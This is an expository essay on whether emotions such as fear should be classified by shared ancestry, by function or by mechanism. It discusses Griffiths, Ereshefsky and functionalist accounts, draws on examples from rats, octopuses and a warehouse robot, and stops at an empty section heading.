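# Classifying emotions by ancestry, function or mechanism, and what each choice implies for machines

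## What homology, analogy, function and mechanism mean

People attribute fear, anger and other emotions to one another, to many animals and sometimes to machines. Whether these attributions refer to one kind of state or several depends on how one classifies emotions. The three main proposals are to group them by their evolutionary ancestry, by what they do, or by the mechanism that produces them. The choice makes little difference among healthy adult humans, but it matters more for animals distantly related to humans and for engineered systems.

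Suppose four things each detect a danger and withdraw from it. A hiker sees a snake on the path and steps back. A rat smells a cat and retreats into its burrow. An octopus sees a large fish approaching and jets away. A warehouse robot detects that a stack of crates is about to fall and backs away. Which of the four are in the same state?

Someone who classifies by ancestry will group the hiker with the rat, because humans and rats inherited their response to danger from a common ancestor, and will leave out the robot, which inherited nothing from any animal. The octopus is harder to place, since its line split from that of the vertebrates very early. The philosopher of science Paul Griffiths, in *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?*, treats fear in the rat and the octopus as separate products of evolution that meet the same need. Someone who classifies by function can group all four together, since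 each has a state that registers danger and causes retreat. Someone who classifies by mechanism needs to know how each state is produced. If the robot runs a one-line rule that reverses the motors when a sensor reading passes a threshold, it probably belongs in a group of its own. If its engineers copied the relevant circuits of a rat's brain in detail, it belongs with the rat and the hiker, and the octopus may be the one left out.

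### Homology, analogy and convergence

The vocabulary of ancestry comes from comparative anatomy and is older than the theory of evolution. The British anatomist Richard Owen fixed the terms in 1843. According to *Homology*, by the philosopher Ingo Brigandt, Owen defined a homologue as the "same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function", and an analogue as a part that has the same function as some part of another animal. Anatomists of the time had no agreed theory of what made two organs "the same", but they recognized sameness by position and by development from the same precursor in the embryo. Position was a useful guide because a given bone tends to adjoin the same neighbouring bones in every species, however much its shape changes.

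After Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, biologists came to explain these correspondences by common ancestry, and later to define them by it. From here on, homology has this Darwinian meaning. Two traits are homologues if they correspond because they descend from one ancestral trait, whatever they now look like or do. The human hand and the foot of a lizard are homologues because both go back to an ancestor that lived more than 300 million years ago, as *Bringing Homologies Into Focus* (Thanukos, 2008) explains. The front teeth of a beaver and the tusks of an elephant are also homologues, though they look very different.

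The word "descend" needs some care because traits, such as a bird's wing, do not themselves reproduce. In *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*, Griffiths reports the biologist Günter Wagner's objection that the Darwinian definition assumes, without explaining why, that a part of the offspring is the same part as one in the parent. Wagner and others therefore prefer a developmental definition, under which two parts are homologous if an account of how organisms grow identifies them as instances of one developmental phenomenon. Unlike the Darwinian definition, this one also covers repeated parts within a single body, such as vertebrae. The Darwinian definition is usually enough for comparing species, which is what the question about fear involves.

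Analogy is likeness between traits that do the same job but arose separately. This is narrower than Owen's usage, which did not exclude organs with a shared origin. Evolution produces such likenesses through convergence, in which different lineages separately evolve similar traits, often because they face similar problems. Thanukos gives the example of human and squid eyes. Both have a lens, an iris and a retina, but the animals' last common ancestor may have had only a few light-sensitive cells. The robot's response to danger is analogous to the hiker's in this sense, but it is not convergent, because the robot has no evolutionary lineage.

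Whether two traits are homologous depends on how they are described. A bat's wing and a bird's wing are both forelimbs, each with a humerus, a radius, an ulna and digits in the sequence that the ancestors of both animals already had. But those ancestors could not fly, and bats and birds evolved flight independently. The two wings also work differently. *Bird, Pterosaur, & Bat forelimbs as analogous Wing Structures* (Carr, 2025) describes how the whole forearm supports a bird's wing, while a bat stretches skin between its second and fifth digits and from the fifth digit back to the hind legs. The two are therefore homologous as forelimbs and analogous as wings.

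Some biologists want every claim of homology to specify the level of description. Griffiths quotes Brian Hall's advice that one should always write "homologous as limbs", "homologous as digits" or "homologous as a gene network". Structures can be homologous at one level and not at another. The eyes of humans and squid are analogous as complex organs, but some of their cell types are homologous, and so is Pax6, a gene that helps control how both develop. The same could be true of how octopuses and rats respond to danger. Their responses might have evolved separately as whole systems but still contain cells or genes inherited from a common ancestor. The question of whether octopus fear is homologous to rat fear therefore has no answer until we specify the level at which we are comparing them.

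Biologists disagree about whether homology comes in degrees. Thanukos, following Hall, suggests that homology and its absence may be the ends of a continuum. Griffiths holds that homology is all or nothing. On his account, a sparrow's wing is homologous to a flamingo's wing as a bird wing, to a lizard's leg as a forelimb, and to a lobe-finned fish's pectoral fin as a front paired appendage, and these relations are equally strong and differ only in how inclusive they are. Much of the appearance of degree comes from comparing large structures in which only some parts are homologous. Naming the part being compared at least makes a yes-or-no answer easier to give.

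### Natural kinds and projectability

How emotions are grouped matters partly because scientists study a few cases and draw conclusions about many. A natural kind, in the modest sense used here, is a category whose members are alike enough that findings about some can be extended to the rest. A property that can be reliably extended this way is called projectable. In *Evo-Devo Meets the Mind*, Griffiths uses gold as an example. If one sample of gold dissolves in aqua regia, a mixture of strong acids, other samples probably will too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives things that are both round and green as an example of an arbitrary category. It contains Granny Smith apples and some tennis balls, and a discovery about the apples gives no reason to expect the same of the tennis balls.

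This sense of "natural kind" is modest because it doesn't require exceptionless laws about the members or a hidden essence that they all share, as philosophers often have. Griffiths counts a category as natural to some degree if it allows better-than-chance predictions, though scientists look for categories that do much better. For example, Hodgkin's lymphoma is a useful category for cancer doctors even though they can't predict with certainty from the diagnosis how a patient will respond to treatment.

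A category can also be a natural kind for one purpose and useless for another. The category of domestic pets is of little use to an anatomist, since it includes both goldfish and dogs, but it might support good generalizations in a theory of domestication. Similarly, a way of grouping fear states that suits the study of brains need not suit the study of how animals avoid predators. Griffiths's case for classifying emotions by ancestry depends on which of these groupings psychologists and neuroscientists need.

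A natural kind can include artificial things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives the example of synthetic vitamin C, which belongs to the same chemical kind as the vitamin C in an orange. Philosophers disagree about chemical kinds that exist only in artificial form, but a category that included both human fear and a robot's state would not be wholly artificial. So, on this definition alone, the robot's state is not excluded just because the robot was made in a factory. One can also deny that emotions in general form a natural kind, as Griffiths does, and still hold that fear, or some part of what people call fear, is one.

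### Causal role and selected function

The word "function" has two senses that are easy to confuse. The causal role of a state consists of what now causes it and what it now causes. The selected function of a trait is the past effect for which natural selection favoured it, and which explains why the trait exists. Griffiths, who calls the causal role "causal function", illustrates the difference with an example from genetics. The sequence GAU has the causal role of coding for aspartic acid in an organism if it leads a cell there to insert that amino acid into a protein chain. It has the selected function of coding for aspartic acid if it evolved partly because it had this effect in the organism's ancestors.

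A trait usually has both a causal role and a selected function. A heart pumps blood now, and hearts exist because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive. But each can occur without the other. Some breeds of white domestic duck can barely fly, yet their long wing feathers still have the selected function of providing lift, because that is what the feathers did for the ducks' ancestors. A new mutation that happens to help its bearer has a useful causal role but no selected function yet. The warehouse robot's danger state is somewhat similar, since it has a causal role that anyone can observe but no history of natural selection. Whether a designer's purpose or training could take the place of that history is a further question.

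Whether two states share a function depends, as with homology, on how they are described. Griffiths points out that humans have a single fear response that is much the same for every kind of danger, while many other animals respond quite differently to predators in the air and predators on the ground. All of these states share a function if they are described as responses to danger, but most do not if they are described as responses to hawks. Anyone who classifies fear by function therefore has to decide how specifically to describe that function, and a broad description will include many more systems than a narrow one.

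### Mechanism and multiple realization

A mechanism consists of the parts, activities and organization that produce a phenomenon. A causal role relates a system's inputs to its outputs, and the mechanism is how the system gets from one to the other. In the hiker, the mechanism includes the eyes, the brain circuits that register the snake, the muscles that move the legs back, and the order in which these act. One can describe a mechanism at more than one level. Griffiths distinguishes the computational methods by which an animal processes information about danger from the neural structures that carry out the computations. Two systems might perform the same computations with different structures, as two computers with different chips can run the same program.

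Shared ancestry is evidence of shared mechanism but does not guarantee it. In most mammals, a gene called SRY, on the Y chromosome, starts male development. Some species of *Ellobius*, a genus of burrowing rodents, have lost both the gene and the chromosome. Griffiths notes that biologists still regard the male traits of these animals as homologous to those of other mammals, although part of the mechanism that produces them has changed.

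Multiple realization means that different physical mechanisms can produce the same psychological state. The philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced the idea in 1967 to argue against the view that each kind of mental state is identical to one kind of brain state. According to Polger's *Multiple Realizability* (2024), Putnam argued that mammals, reptiles and molluscs (which include octopuses) can all be hungry or in pain, although their brains are unlikely to be in the same kinds of state when they are. Polger's own example is memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, the mushroom bodies, in bees.

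Scholars disagree about how common multiple realization is. In one experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the ferrets could still see. Critics replied that these ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that the rewired tissue had taken on some of the anatomy of ordinary visual cortex. Multiple realization requires the same psychological state and a relevantly different mechanism, and the critics doubted that the ferrets met both conditions. Any claim that an octopus or a robot realizes fear in its own way would have to meet the same conditions.

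### Feelings and the three criteria

"Fear" can refer to a state that regulates behaviour or to a feeling, which here means the conscious experience of an emotion. According to Griffiths, the neuroscientist Paul MacLean thought of emotion as an inherited form of information processing that shows up in human experience as feelings, a view that separates the processing from the experience. The descriptions of the hiker, the rat, the octopus and the robot mention detection and withdrawal but not feelings. Even if we conclude that the rat or the robot has fear in the regulating sense, it does not follow that it feels afraid. Some philosophers would infer the feeling from the regulating state, but that inference needs an extra premise about consciousness.

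The criteria below concern the regulating state, with human fear as the reference point.

- **Ancestry:** a state is fear if it is homologous, as a response to danger, to fear in humans.
- **Function:** a state is fear if it does the job that fear does in humans, where "job" may mean either its causal role or its selected function.
- **Mechanism:** a state is fear if the parts, activities and organization that produce it are of the same type as those that produce fear in humans.

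## The case for classifying emotions by common ancestry

Classifying emotions by ancestry extends a method that biologists already use for species and body parts. In *Cladistic Classification and Functional Explanation*, Griffiths (1994) argued that biologists should classify traits by their place on the tree of descent, as many already classify species. He applied the idea to emotions in his 1997 book *What Emotions Really Are* and has defended it in several later papers. The philosophers Mohan Matthen and Marc Ereshefsky hold closely related views.

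The proposal starts from species, which are natural kinds in the modest sense even though no list of bodily features defines any of them. Some calves have two heads and some tigers have no stripes, as the University of Vermont's *Griffiths Chapter 8*, a set of course notes on the 1997 book, points out. Species also evolve, so a definition that fits every tiger today might not fit tigers in the distant past. According to Griffiths, a pattern of ancestry and descent unites the members of a species. They are alike because they inherited many of the same features, and because interbreeding and ecological pressures keep them alike.

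Griffiths treats traits in the same way. Griffiths argues that a bone counts as a carpal, one of the small bones of the wrist, because it derives from a particular part of an ancestral limb, whether the animal uses the limb to run, dig or swim. Neuroscientists also classify brain regions by descent. "Amygdala" names a structure that many animals inherited from a common ancestor, so a neuroscientist who studies fear in the amygdala already classifies part of the subject this way. Griffiths proposes to classify fear itself by descent.

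The main alternative in the philosophy of mind is functionalism, which identifies a psychological state by the pattern of inputs and outputs it connects. Ereshefsky (2007) points out in *Psychological categories as homologies* that functionalists allow that a human and a hypothetical extraterrestrial could both be in pain, in the same sense, even though they share no ancestry. The ancestry criterion rules this out, however similar their states are.

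### The argument from causal depth

Griffiths's main argument for classifying by ancestry is the "argument from causal depth". It can be set out in four steps:

1. Psychologists, and neuropsychologists above all, want to find the mechanisms that produce behaviour. They therefore need categories whose members have similar mechanisms, so that what they learn from one case holds for others.
2. There are usually several ways to perform a task. Two traits that do the same job may therefore have quite different mechanisms.
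3. Because offspring resemble their parents in most respects, homologous traits tend to keep similar mechanisms even when their functions change.
4. Categories based on ancestry therefore serve psychology better than categories based on function.

Griffiths illustrates the argument with two pairs of animals. Humans and chimpanzees inherited fear from a common ancestor. What counts as dangerous differs slightly between the two species, and evolution may have altered what fear does in each. But Griffiths predicts that they process information about danger in very similar ways, using neural structures that are even more alike. Rats and octopuses also both avoid danger, but Griffiths thinks their fear evolved separately, so there is little reason to expect that they avoid it in the same way.

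Some findings would still carry over from the rat to the octopus. Any animal that watches for predators has to decide whether an uncertain sign, such as a moving shadow, is worth a response. It will sometimes flee from nothing and sometimes ignore a real threat. An animal eating a valuable meal loses more by fleeing, so it should tolerate a higher risk of missing a predator than an animal with less to lose. Griffiths accepts that predictions like this apply to any animal that has to detect predators. But they cover only the behaviour that a good solution should produce. They are little help in working out how the animal computes its response, and even less help in working out which parts of its brain are involved.

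Close study of homologues tends to reveal similarities that are not obvious at first. Chimpanzee threat displays look very different from human anger, but researchers can see that the two are homologous once they identify which facial muscles move and in what order. Griffiths thinks the same is "almost certainly true" of the neural mechanisms that control those muscles, though this is a prediction from the anatomy rather than a separate finding about the brain.

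The better evidence that descent preserves mechanism comes from research on rats. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux based an influential account of fear in the human brain largely on studies of rats, which are much more distantly related to humans than chimpanzees are. If rat and human fear did not share much of their mechanism, this method should have failed. LeDoux has since objected to how philosophers use his work, arguing that the word "fear" adds a "surplus meaning" to the neural data because it implies a conscious experience, as the philosopher Raamy Majeed reports in *The New LeDoux*. This objection barely weakens Griffiths's argument, which requires only that rats and humans share mechanisms for responding to danger.

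The argument also assumes that psychological tasks have more than one solution. If there were only one way to compute a response to danger, and only one kind of neural structure that could do it, rats and octopuses would have to share a mechanism even though they evolved it separately. Griffiths finds a single solution highly implausible for most psychological functions, given how often evolution has solved the same anatomical problem in different ways. He accepts that inferences from shared ancestry to shared mechanism sometimes fail, and claims only that they fail less often than inferences from shared function.

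### A toy model

A simple model makes it clearer what the argument depends on. It is an illustration and does not come from Griffiths.

Suppose that *n* different mechanisms could perform some task, and that a lineage which evolves the ability from scratch ends up with mechanism *i* with probability pᵢ. If two lineages do this independently, the probability that both end up with mechanism *i* is pᵢ². The probability that they match, whichever mechanism it is, is the sum of these terms:

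S = Σpᵢ² = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

Now suppose that two lineages inherited the ability from a common ancestor. With probability *r* both have kept the ancestral mechanism, so they match. Otherwise at least one has replaced it, and the model assumes that they then match only as often as independent lineages do. The probability that the homologues match is therefore:

H = r + (1 − r)S

The difference between the two probabilities is *r*(1 − *S*). So ancestry is a much better guide to mechanism than function is when lineages usually keep the mechanisms they inherit (*r* is high) and separate lineages would rarely arrive at the same one (*S* is low). The table gives three cases.

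| Possible mechanisms | r | Separately evolved traits match | Homologous traits match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, equally likely | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| Two, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.9 | about 0.91 | about 0.99 |
| Five, equally likely | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

In the first case, which is the kind Griffiths has in mind, a researcher who assumes that two homologues share a mechanism will be right 92% of the time, compared with 20% for traits that share only a function. In the second case, the task has one likely solution, so shared ancestry is almost no better a guide than shared function. The third case might represent distant relatives whose mechanisms have had longer to change. Ancestry still helps there, but a researcher who relies on it will be wrong more than half the time.

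Nobody knows the values of S and *r* for fear, and they probably depend on how finely one describes the mechanism. There may be only a few good methods for deciding whether a shadow is a predator, but many arrangements of neurons that could implement them. If so, an octopus and a rat could easily use the same method with different arrangements of neurons, and ancestry would matter more to a neuroscientist than to someone who studies computation. This fits Griffiths's view that the argument is strongest in neuropsychology.

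The model also simplifies by treating a mechanism as either shared or not shared by two animals, whereas real mechanisms can match in some parts and differ in others. It assumes that separate lineages are fully independent, but lineages that inherited some of the same genes or cell types might be more likely to evolve similar mechanisms, which would raise S.

### Why homology may be easier to establish than selected function

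Griffiths's second argument concerns what biologists can find out. A classification is of little use if researchers cannot tell what belongs in each category, or have to reclassify things whenever theories change. Griffiths gives three reasons to think that classifying by homology avoids these problems better than classifying by selected function.

An emotion's selected function is hard to establish, partly because the environment does not contain a fixed number of problems for natural selection to solve. Danger from predators could be one problem or several, with snakes posing one and big cats another. Which description is right depends partly on the animal, especially on whether it can develop a separate response to each threat. Human fear is a complicated case. The response is much the same for every danger, but the system that detects danger is primed to react to crude snake-like shapes,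 while most other things frighten people only after relevant experience. A researcher therefore needs to know a good deal about how fear works before working out what it was selected for. Griffiths grants that this shows only that selected function is hard to establish, and does not directly compare it with homology.

Another reason to classify emotions by ancestry rather than function is that biologists need to know a trait's ancestry to test hypotheses about why it evolved. They need to know what it evolved from, and Griffiths likens doing without this to explaining the American Revolution without knowing which country seceded from which. They also need to know how many times it evolved. Suppose forty species of ground-nesting bird all freeze when a hawk passes. If each species evolved the habit separately, there are forty pieces of evidence that freezing is an adaptation to nesting on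 the ground, but if all forty inherited it from one ancestor, there is only one. Biologists therefore have to settle the homology before they can count the evidence for the function, whereas they can usually establish a homology without knowing what the trait was selected for.

Griffiths goes further and argues that selected function logically depends on homology. A trait has a selected function only if it belongs to a line of traits with a history of selection. Traits do not reproduce, so they form such a line only because the parts of ancestors and descendants correspond, and corresponding parts are homologues. The philosophers Alex Rosenberg and Karen Neander reply in *Are Homologies (SE or CR) Function Free?* that biologists must very often consider selected function to judge what is homologous. If they are right, classifying emotions by ancestry may often depend on judgments about function.

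The remaining reason is that judgements of homology have been more stable than judgements of function. Before Darwin published, biologists had agreed on some quite subtle homologies, such as the correspondence between the hyoid bone in the throat and the gill arches of fish. Later biologists kept both the results and the main methods, even as their theory of homology changed. In contrast, evolutionary psychologists now reject many of the functions that Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, assigned to behaviours such as aggression. Griffiths is inclined to think that this difference is general but admits that showing it would take an extensive review of cases.

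Even if all three reasons are sound, they show only that ancestry is more convenient to work with. A stable category can still be the wrong one for a given purpose. Griffiths therefore treats the three reasons as secondary to the argument from causal depth.

### How much a single homologue can vary

Ereshefsky supports the ancestry criterion with examples from ethology, the study of animal behaviour. Ethologists often treat behaviours as homologous even when different movements produce them. One grasshopper species sings by rubbing its forewings with its legs, and another by rubbing its legs with its mandibles. Biologists have classed the songs as homologous because they think the grasshoppers inherited the song from a common ancestor and the body parts that produce it later diverged. Homologous patterns of muscle activity can also produce behaviours that are not homologous.

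Ereshefsky thinks that "non-doxastic" fear, which does not depend on what the person or animal believes, varies in a similar way. Rhesus monkeys express it differently depending on the social environment they grew up in. Americans and Japanese people also display negative emotions differently, and the evidence again points to upbringing. On Ereshefsky's account, these are all instances of one emotion because they share an evolutionary history, and their differences are a matter for the study of individual development. Each homologue has a set of developmental causes, partly independent of those for other traits, that produces it reliably but lets it vary within limits.

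Ereshefsky can therefore explain multiple realization by saying that two animals inherited the same state and the mechanism changed in at least one of the lineages. Functionalists also allow one state to have many mechanisms, but they count it as one state because it does the same job in every case.

Ereshefsky argues that ancestry also explains things that function cannot. Birds have one pair of wings and most flying insects have two. Both arrangements work, so the requirements of flight don't explain the difference. It arose because bird wings evolved from the forelimbs of dinosaurs, while insect wings, on the account Ereshefsky follows, evolved from the gills of crustaceans, which had many segments. Similarly, different developmental histories could explain why fear looks different in different primates, even though its function in each is to respond to danger.

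Matthen applied this approach to fear in a 1998 paper, *Biological Universals and the Nature of Fear*. According to Ereshefsky, Matthen and Griffiths both hold that the ancestry of a psychological category explains its properties better than its function does. In *Defining Vision* (2007), Matthen argues that colour vision functions differently in birds and mammals because each kind evolved to meet the special needs of the different visual systems that came before it. If the same is true of fear, "the function of fear" may be too general a phrase to pick out one job that fear does in every animal that has it, and one would have to specify the lineage.

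Ereshefsky's account is in some tension with the argument from causal depth, because Griffiths recommends ancestry as a good guide to mechanism, while Ereshefsky recommends it partly because it can keep traits in one category when their mechanisms differ. In the toy model, the more often homologues vary as grasshopper songs do, the lower *r* is and the weaker Griffiths's argument becomes. The two positions are compatible if such variation is common enough to need explaining but not so common that homologues stop being a useful guide to each other. How often homologous emotions vary in this way is an empirical question.

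Much of Griffiths's case rests on practical considerations. The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle objected that neuroscientists want to know what brain structures do now and are less interested in why they evolved. Griffiths replied that she had confused classification by ancestry with classification by selected function, but agreed that the ultimate goal is to know what the structures do. On this view, homology interests neuroscientists mainly because they have to study animals to learn about humans. If researchers could examine the mechanisms of human fear directly and completely, the argument from causal depth would give them little further reason to ask about ancestry. Ereshefsky's claim that shared history is what makes two states the same would still apply, but it needs another defence.

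It is also unclear how many traits "fear" covers, even within one species. *Against Functional Reductionism in Cognitive Science* (Khalidi, 2005) discusses experiments on infant rhesus monkeys, which coo when left alone, freeze near a stranger who avoids eye contact, and bark or bare their teeth at a stranger who stares at them. Drugs that act on the brain's opiate system changed how often the monkeys cooed but not how much they froze or barked, and diazepam, a sedative, did roughly the reverse. Khalidi concludes that no single neural state underlies all three responses. A defender of the ancestry criterion could accept this and trace each response's ancestry separately, but then the scientifically useful category would be narrower than fear.

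### Affect programs and complex emotions

Griffiths thinks that only some of the states people call emotions belong in a category based on shared ancestry. In his example, you are waiting in line outside a nightclub when someone pokes you sharply in the back. You spin round with a threatening expression, your body prepares to fight and your attention fixes on the person behind you. If she only tripped and is smiling apologetically, the anger passes. This reaction is an affect program, a fast, automatic response that occurs in all human cultures and depends on old brain structures that humans share with many other vertebrates.

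Griffiths contrasts this with someone in a failing marriage who reflects on a long pattern of fault-finding and put-downs and feels deeply guilty. Such guilt depends on elaborate thought about complicated information. Griffiths first called these states "higher cognitive emotions" but came to regret the name because it suggested he had a theory of them. He now prefers "complex emotions", which better reflects how little anyone knows about what they have in common.

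Griffiths gives several reasons to doubt some theorists' view that complex emotions are blends of affect programs. Sexual jealousy and moral indignation respond to features of a situation that the simple triggers of anger, fear and disgust would not cover, even in combination. Guilt can last through a long negotiation with a spouse and lawyers and influence which demands a person gives in to. An affect program is brief and has less direct control over long-term plans. Griffiths also denies that every complex emotion shows on the face as a mixture of the basic expressions.

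Griffiths finds more promise in the proposal that a complex emotion is an affect program combined with further thought. The philosopher Jesse Prinz compares affect programs to shots of liquor and complex emotions to cocktails made with them. Another philosopher, Simon Blackburn, argues that Griffiths was wrong to separate the two kinds. He cites work by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio which suggests that even sophisticated decisions draw on the brain structures behind basic emotions. Griffiths replies that affect programs can occur on their own and can even contradict a person's considered judgement. Someone with a phobia may know that a spider is harmless and still panic. But this does not show that complex emotions can occur without affect programs, which, as Griffiths recognizes, is probably what Blackburn doubts.

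If Griffiths is right, "emotion" is like "jade", a word people use as if it named one mineral although it covers two, jadeite and nephrite. Geologists have to study the two separately, and Griffiths thinks psychologists should do the same with affect programs and complex emotions. Majeed (2020), in *Is Fear a Natural Kind?*, describes this position as cautious because it still treats basic emotions such as fear and anger as natural kinds. Constructionists, who think people assemble emotions from more general psychological ingredients, deny that even basic emotions are natural kinds. Other philosophers accept Griffiths's method but disagree about which emotions, such as shame, belong in which group.

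Griffiths says that the different kinds of fear are analogous because they are all responses to danger. Jumping back from a snake and worrying for months about losing a job might therefore share a functional category but not an ancestral one. Anyone who takes human fear as the reference point has to specify which of these states they mean. The affect program, as in the snake example, is the obvious choice because it has clear homologues in other animals. But then some of what people ordinarily call fear would not count as fear under the ancestry criterion.

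### The purposes that ancestry serves

The argument from causal depth concerns what psychologists and neuroscientists need. Griffiths does not claim that ancestry is the best basis for every purpose. He holds that categories are natural "only relative to specific domain(s) of properties". A category based on ancestry supports predictions about anatomy, physiology and neural mechanism. The University of Vermont notes give the example of crocodiles and birds, which are both archosaurs. Knowing this helps explain why both build nests, make complex sounds and care for their young, and suggests where to look for further similarities.

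Categories based on function support predictions of a different kind. Ecologists can test their theory of how animals should search for food on any animal that forages, whether a bird, a mammal or a snake. If the theory succeeds with one, they have more reason to expect it to succeed with another, even if the two share no relevant mechanism. Functional categories are also broader. The category of wings, for example, includes the separately evolved wings of birds, bats, pterosaurs and insects. *Are Homologies (SE or CR) Function Free?* quotes a 1994 passage in which Griffiths wrote that if functional categories have any value to biology, it must come from this greater generality.

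Griffiths's position on how to combine ancestry and function is not entirely settled. In the 1994 paper, Griffiths considered a compromise in which each would serve a different level of biological explanation, but rejected it in favour of an essentially ancestral view of traits. The 1997 book, as the University of Vermont notes describe it, seems more accommodating. It distinguishes several levels of explanation and lets ecologists use functional categories while anatomists and physiologists use ancestral ones. In the later papers, Griffiths states explicitly that biologists need both.

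On the more accommodating view, there is good reason to classify fear by ancestry if the aim is to extend findings about brains from one animal to another, but much less reason if the aim is to predict how an unfamiliar system will behave when it detects a threat. An ecologist studying a forager wants something closer to that kind of prediction.

In *What Emotions Really Are*, Griffiths observes that people hesitate to call an octopus or an artificial intelligence really afraid. They may hesitate because the ordinary concept of fear requires shared ancestry, but they may also doubt that the octopus or the machine feels anything, or find it hard to read the behaviour of something so unlike themselves. Even if ordinary speakers did have ancestry in mind, that would only show how they use the word. Griffiths himself insists that how people use a concept and whether it picks out a natural kind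 are separate questions. For example, astronomers can define "superlunary" precisely, as "outside the orbit of the moon", but since Galileo they have agreed that the things out there do not form a natural kind.

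## The case for classifying emotions by what they do

A biologist can often see what an unfamiliar animal does long before anyone has worked out its ancestry or examined its nervous system. In *Investigating Emotions as Functional States Distinct From Feelings* (2018), the neuroscientist Ralph Adolphs and the philosopher Daniel Andler argue that a science of emotion should likewise start with evidence of what emotions do. As functionalists, they think researchers should first identify an emotion by its causes and effects, and then ask how a brain, or anything else, produces it.

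### What alien scientists would infer

Adolphs and Andler imagine aliens who land on earth and try to explain how people and animals behave. The aliens are skilled scientists but have none of our concepts of the mind, including conscious experience. They could explain some movements, such as reflexes, by linking a stimulus directly to a response. To explain more complex behaviour, they would have to infer internal states they cannot observe. Adolphs and Andler think one class of these states would roughly correspond to emotions, though the aliens might divide the class differently and have no category that matches "fear" or "sadness".

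The aliens would need internal states because stimuli and behaviour are connected in so many ways. A smell, a moving shadow or the place of an earlier attack can each frighten a rat, and a frightened rat may freeze, run, hide or fight. If any of twenty signs of danger can lead to any of five responses, a theory that connects each sign directly to each response needs a hundred links. If all the signs produce one internal state, which then produces the responses, the theory needs only twenty-five. Adolphs and Andler call this pattern "fan-in, fan-out", and they think it explains why behaviourists, who tried to do without internal states, could not account for behaviour.

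On this view, emotions control behaviour at a level between reflexes and deliberation. A reflex has one kind of input and one kind of output, and ends almost at once. Deliberation has no preset limit on its inputs, outputs or duration. An emotion has a limited range of innate triggers, which learning can greatly extend, and a limited range of responses. Adolphs and Andler call this "semiflexibility". They also borrow Herbert Simon's idea that emotions interrupt whatever else is going on. An antelope that sees a lion has to stop grazing, and a quick, roughly right response will serve it better than a slow, thorough one.

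Adolphs and Andler leave feelings out of the aliens' science. They think researchers can make progress without them, just as vision scientists have studied how animals process what they see without first explaining visual experience, though they don't deny that feelings exist or matter. Feelings would also be a poor starting point. Pain and hunger feel good or bad and motivate behaviour, just as emotions do, so it is hard to say what makes a feeling an emotional one. And since the only measure of feelings that researchers agree on is what people say about them, a science that began with feelings could not study infants or animals. Some researchers handle this problem by using terms such as "fear-like", which, according to *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions*, signal that the researcher takes no position on what the animal experiences.

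Adolphs and Andler are equally doubtful about starting with the brain. A dermatologist may be unable to tell sunburn from a chemical burn by looking at the skin, because a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it. They think the same is true of emotions. An emotion may well be a brain state, but without knowing what caused the state and what it led to, someone looking at the brain could not tell which emotion it was, or whether it was an emotion at all.

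### The features of an emotion

To say what sets emotions apart from other internal states, Adolphs and Andler took clear examples of emotions and asked what they had in common. Their provisional list includes the following features:

- An emotion can be more or less intense.
- It has a valence, which means that it is positive or negative.
- It depends on an appraisal, or evaluation, of the stimulus.
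- It persists for seconds or minutes, often after the stimulus has gone.
- Many different stimuli can cause it, and it can cause many different responses.
- It engages the whole organism, unlike a reflex.
- It tends to take control of behaviour, though the organism can sometimes regulate it.
- Its outward expression can communicate something to others.

An emotion should have most of these features but need not have all. Adolphs's earlier paper *How should neuroscience study emotions?* (2017) also listed learning, since most things that frighten an animal do so only because of its past experience. Adolphs stressed that a single behaviour rarely identifies an emotion. A hissing cat may be afraid, angry or both. To find out, a researcher would have to present the cat with other stimuli and see what it does.

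The approach grew out of work on animals very unlike humans. Anderson and Adolphs (2014), in *A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny*, proposed that biologists look for "emotion primitives", basic properties that emotional states share across species. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* lists four of them: valence, persistence, intensity, and generalization (the same state can occur in different contexts or follow different stimuli). Anderson and Adolphs give most attention to intensity, which they call scalability. A growing threat can change the kind of response as well as its strength. As a predator gets closer, many prey animals switch from freezing, which helps them avoid detection, to flight. An octopus similarly switches from camouflage to squirting ink and jetting away.

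Anderson and Adolphs also claim that the internal state causes the behaviour. The psychologist William James argued that people feel afraid because they run from the bear, and many psychologists since have treated behaviour as part of the emotion. Anderson and Adolphs think experiments on simple animals can help settle the matter. Researchers can switch particular neurons in a fruit fly on or off to test whether changing the state changes what the fly does.

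Functionalists who study flies ask whether a fly has any state with the general properties of an emotion, not whether it has fear. They say that such a state need not be homologous to any human emotion. The review *Animal emotion* calls such definitions prescriptive. Researchers choose some key features of human emotions and decide that "emotion" in animals will mean a state with those features. A fly could therefore meet the definition without having fear, anger or any other emotion that humans have a word for. A functionalist needs a more specific description to attribute fear in particular.

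### Fear as a causal role

The philosopher Juan Loaiza gives a short description of this kind. According to Loaiza (2022), in *Non-Human Animal Emotions*, a system is afraid if it perceives an event, evaluates it as dangerous, and then considers and adopts a strategy of fleeing or fighting. Loaiza expects the full description to be more detailed. Combining it with the features above gives something like this for a rat that smells a cat:

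| Part of the causal role | What happens in the rat |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The smell of the cat, or anything the rat has learned to associate with danger, such as a sound that came before an earlier attack |
| Internal changes | The rat evaluates the smell as a sign of danger, stops looking for food, attends to further signs and learns that this place is dangerous. The state grows stronger as the cat approaches and outlasts the smell. |
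| Outputs | Freezing while the cat is some way off, flight when it is near, fighting if there is no way out, and bodily changes such as a faster heartbeat |

On this view, a state is fear if it fits the whole pattern. No single row is enough, because a rat might also run to chase food or attend closely to a smell out of curiosity. A functionalist also has to describe how fear and other states, such as hunger, affect each other, since a very hungry rat may go on eating for longer before it flees.

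Some of what the rat does is not part of fear's role. Adolphs and Andler point out that fear makes an animal want to get away from a predator but does not determine whether it turns left or right, which depends on the terrain, the light and the systems that control movement. This distinction helps a functionalist decide how specific the description of the role should be. Mentioning running would exclude the octopus, but a description that says only that the animal escapes, and that its defences change as the threat grows, can include both animals.

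### Loaiza's replies to the ancestry view

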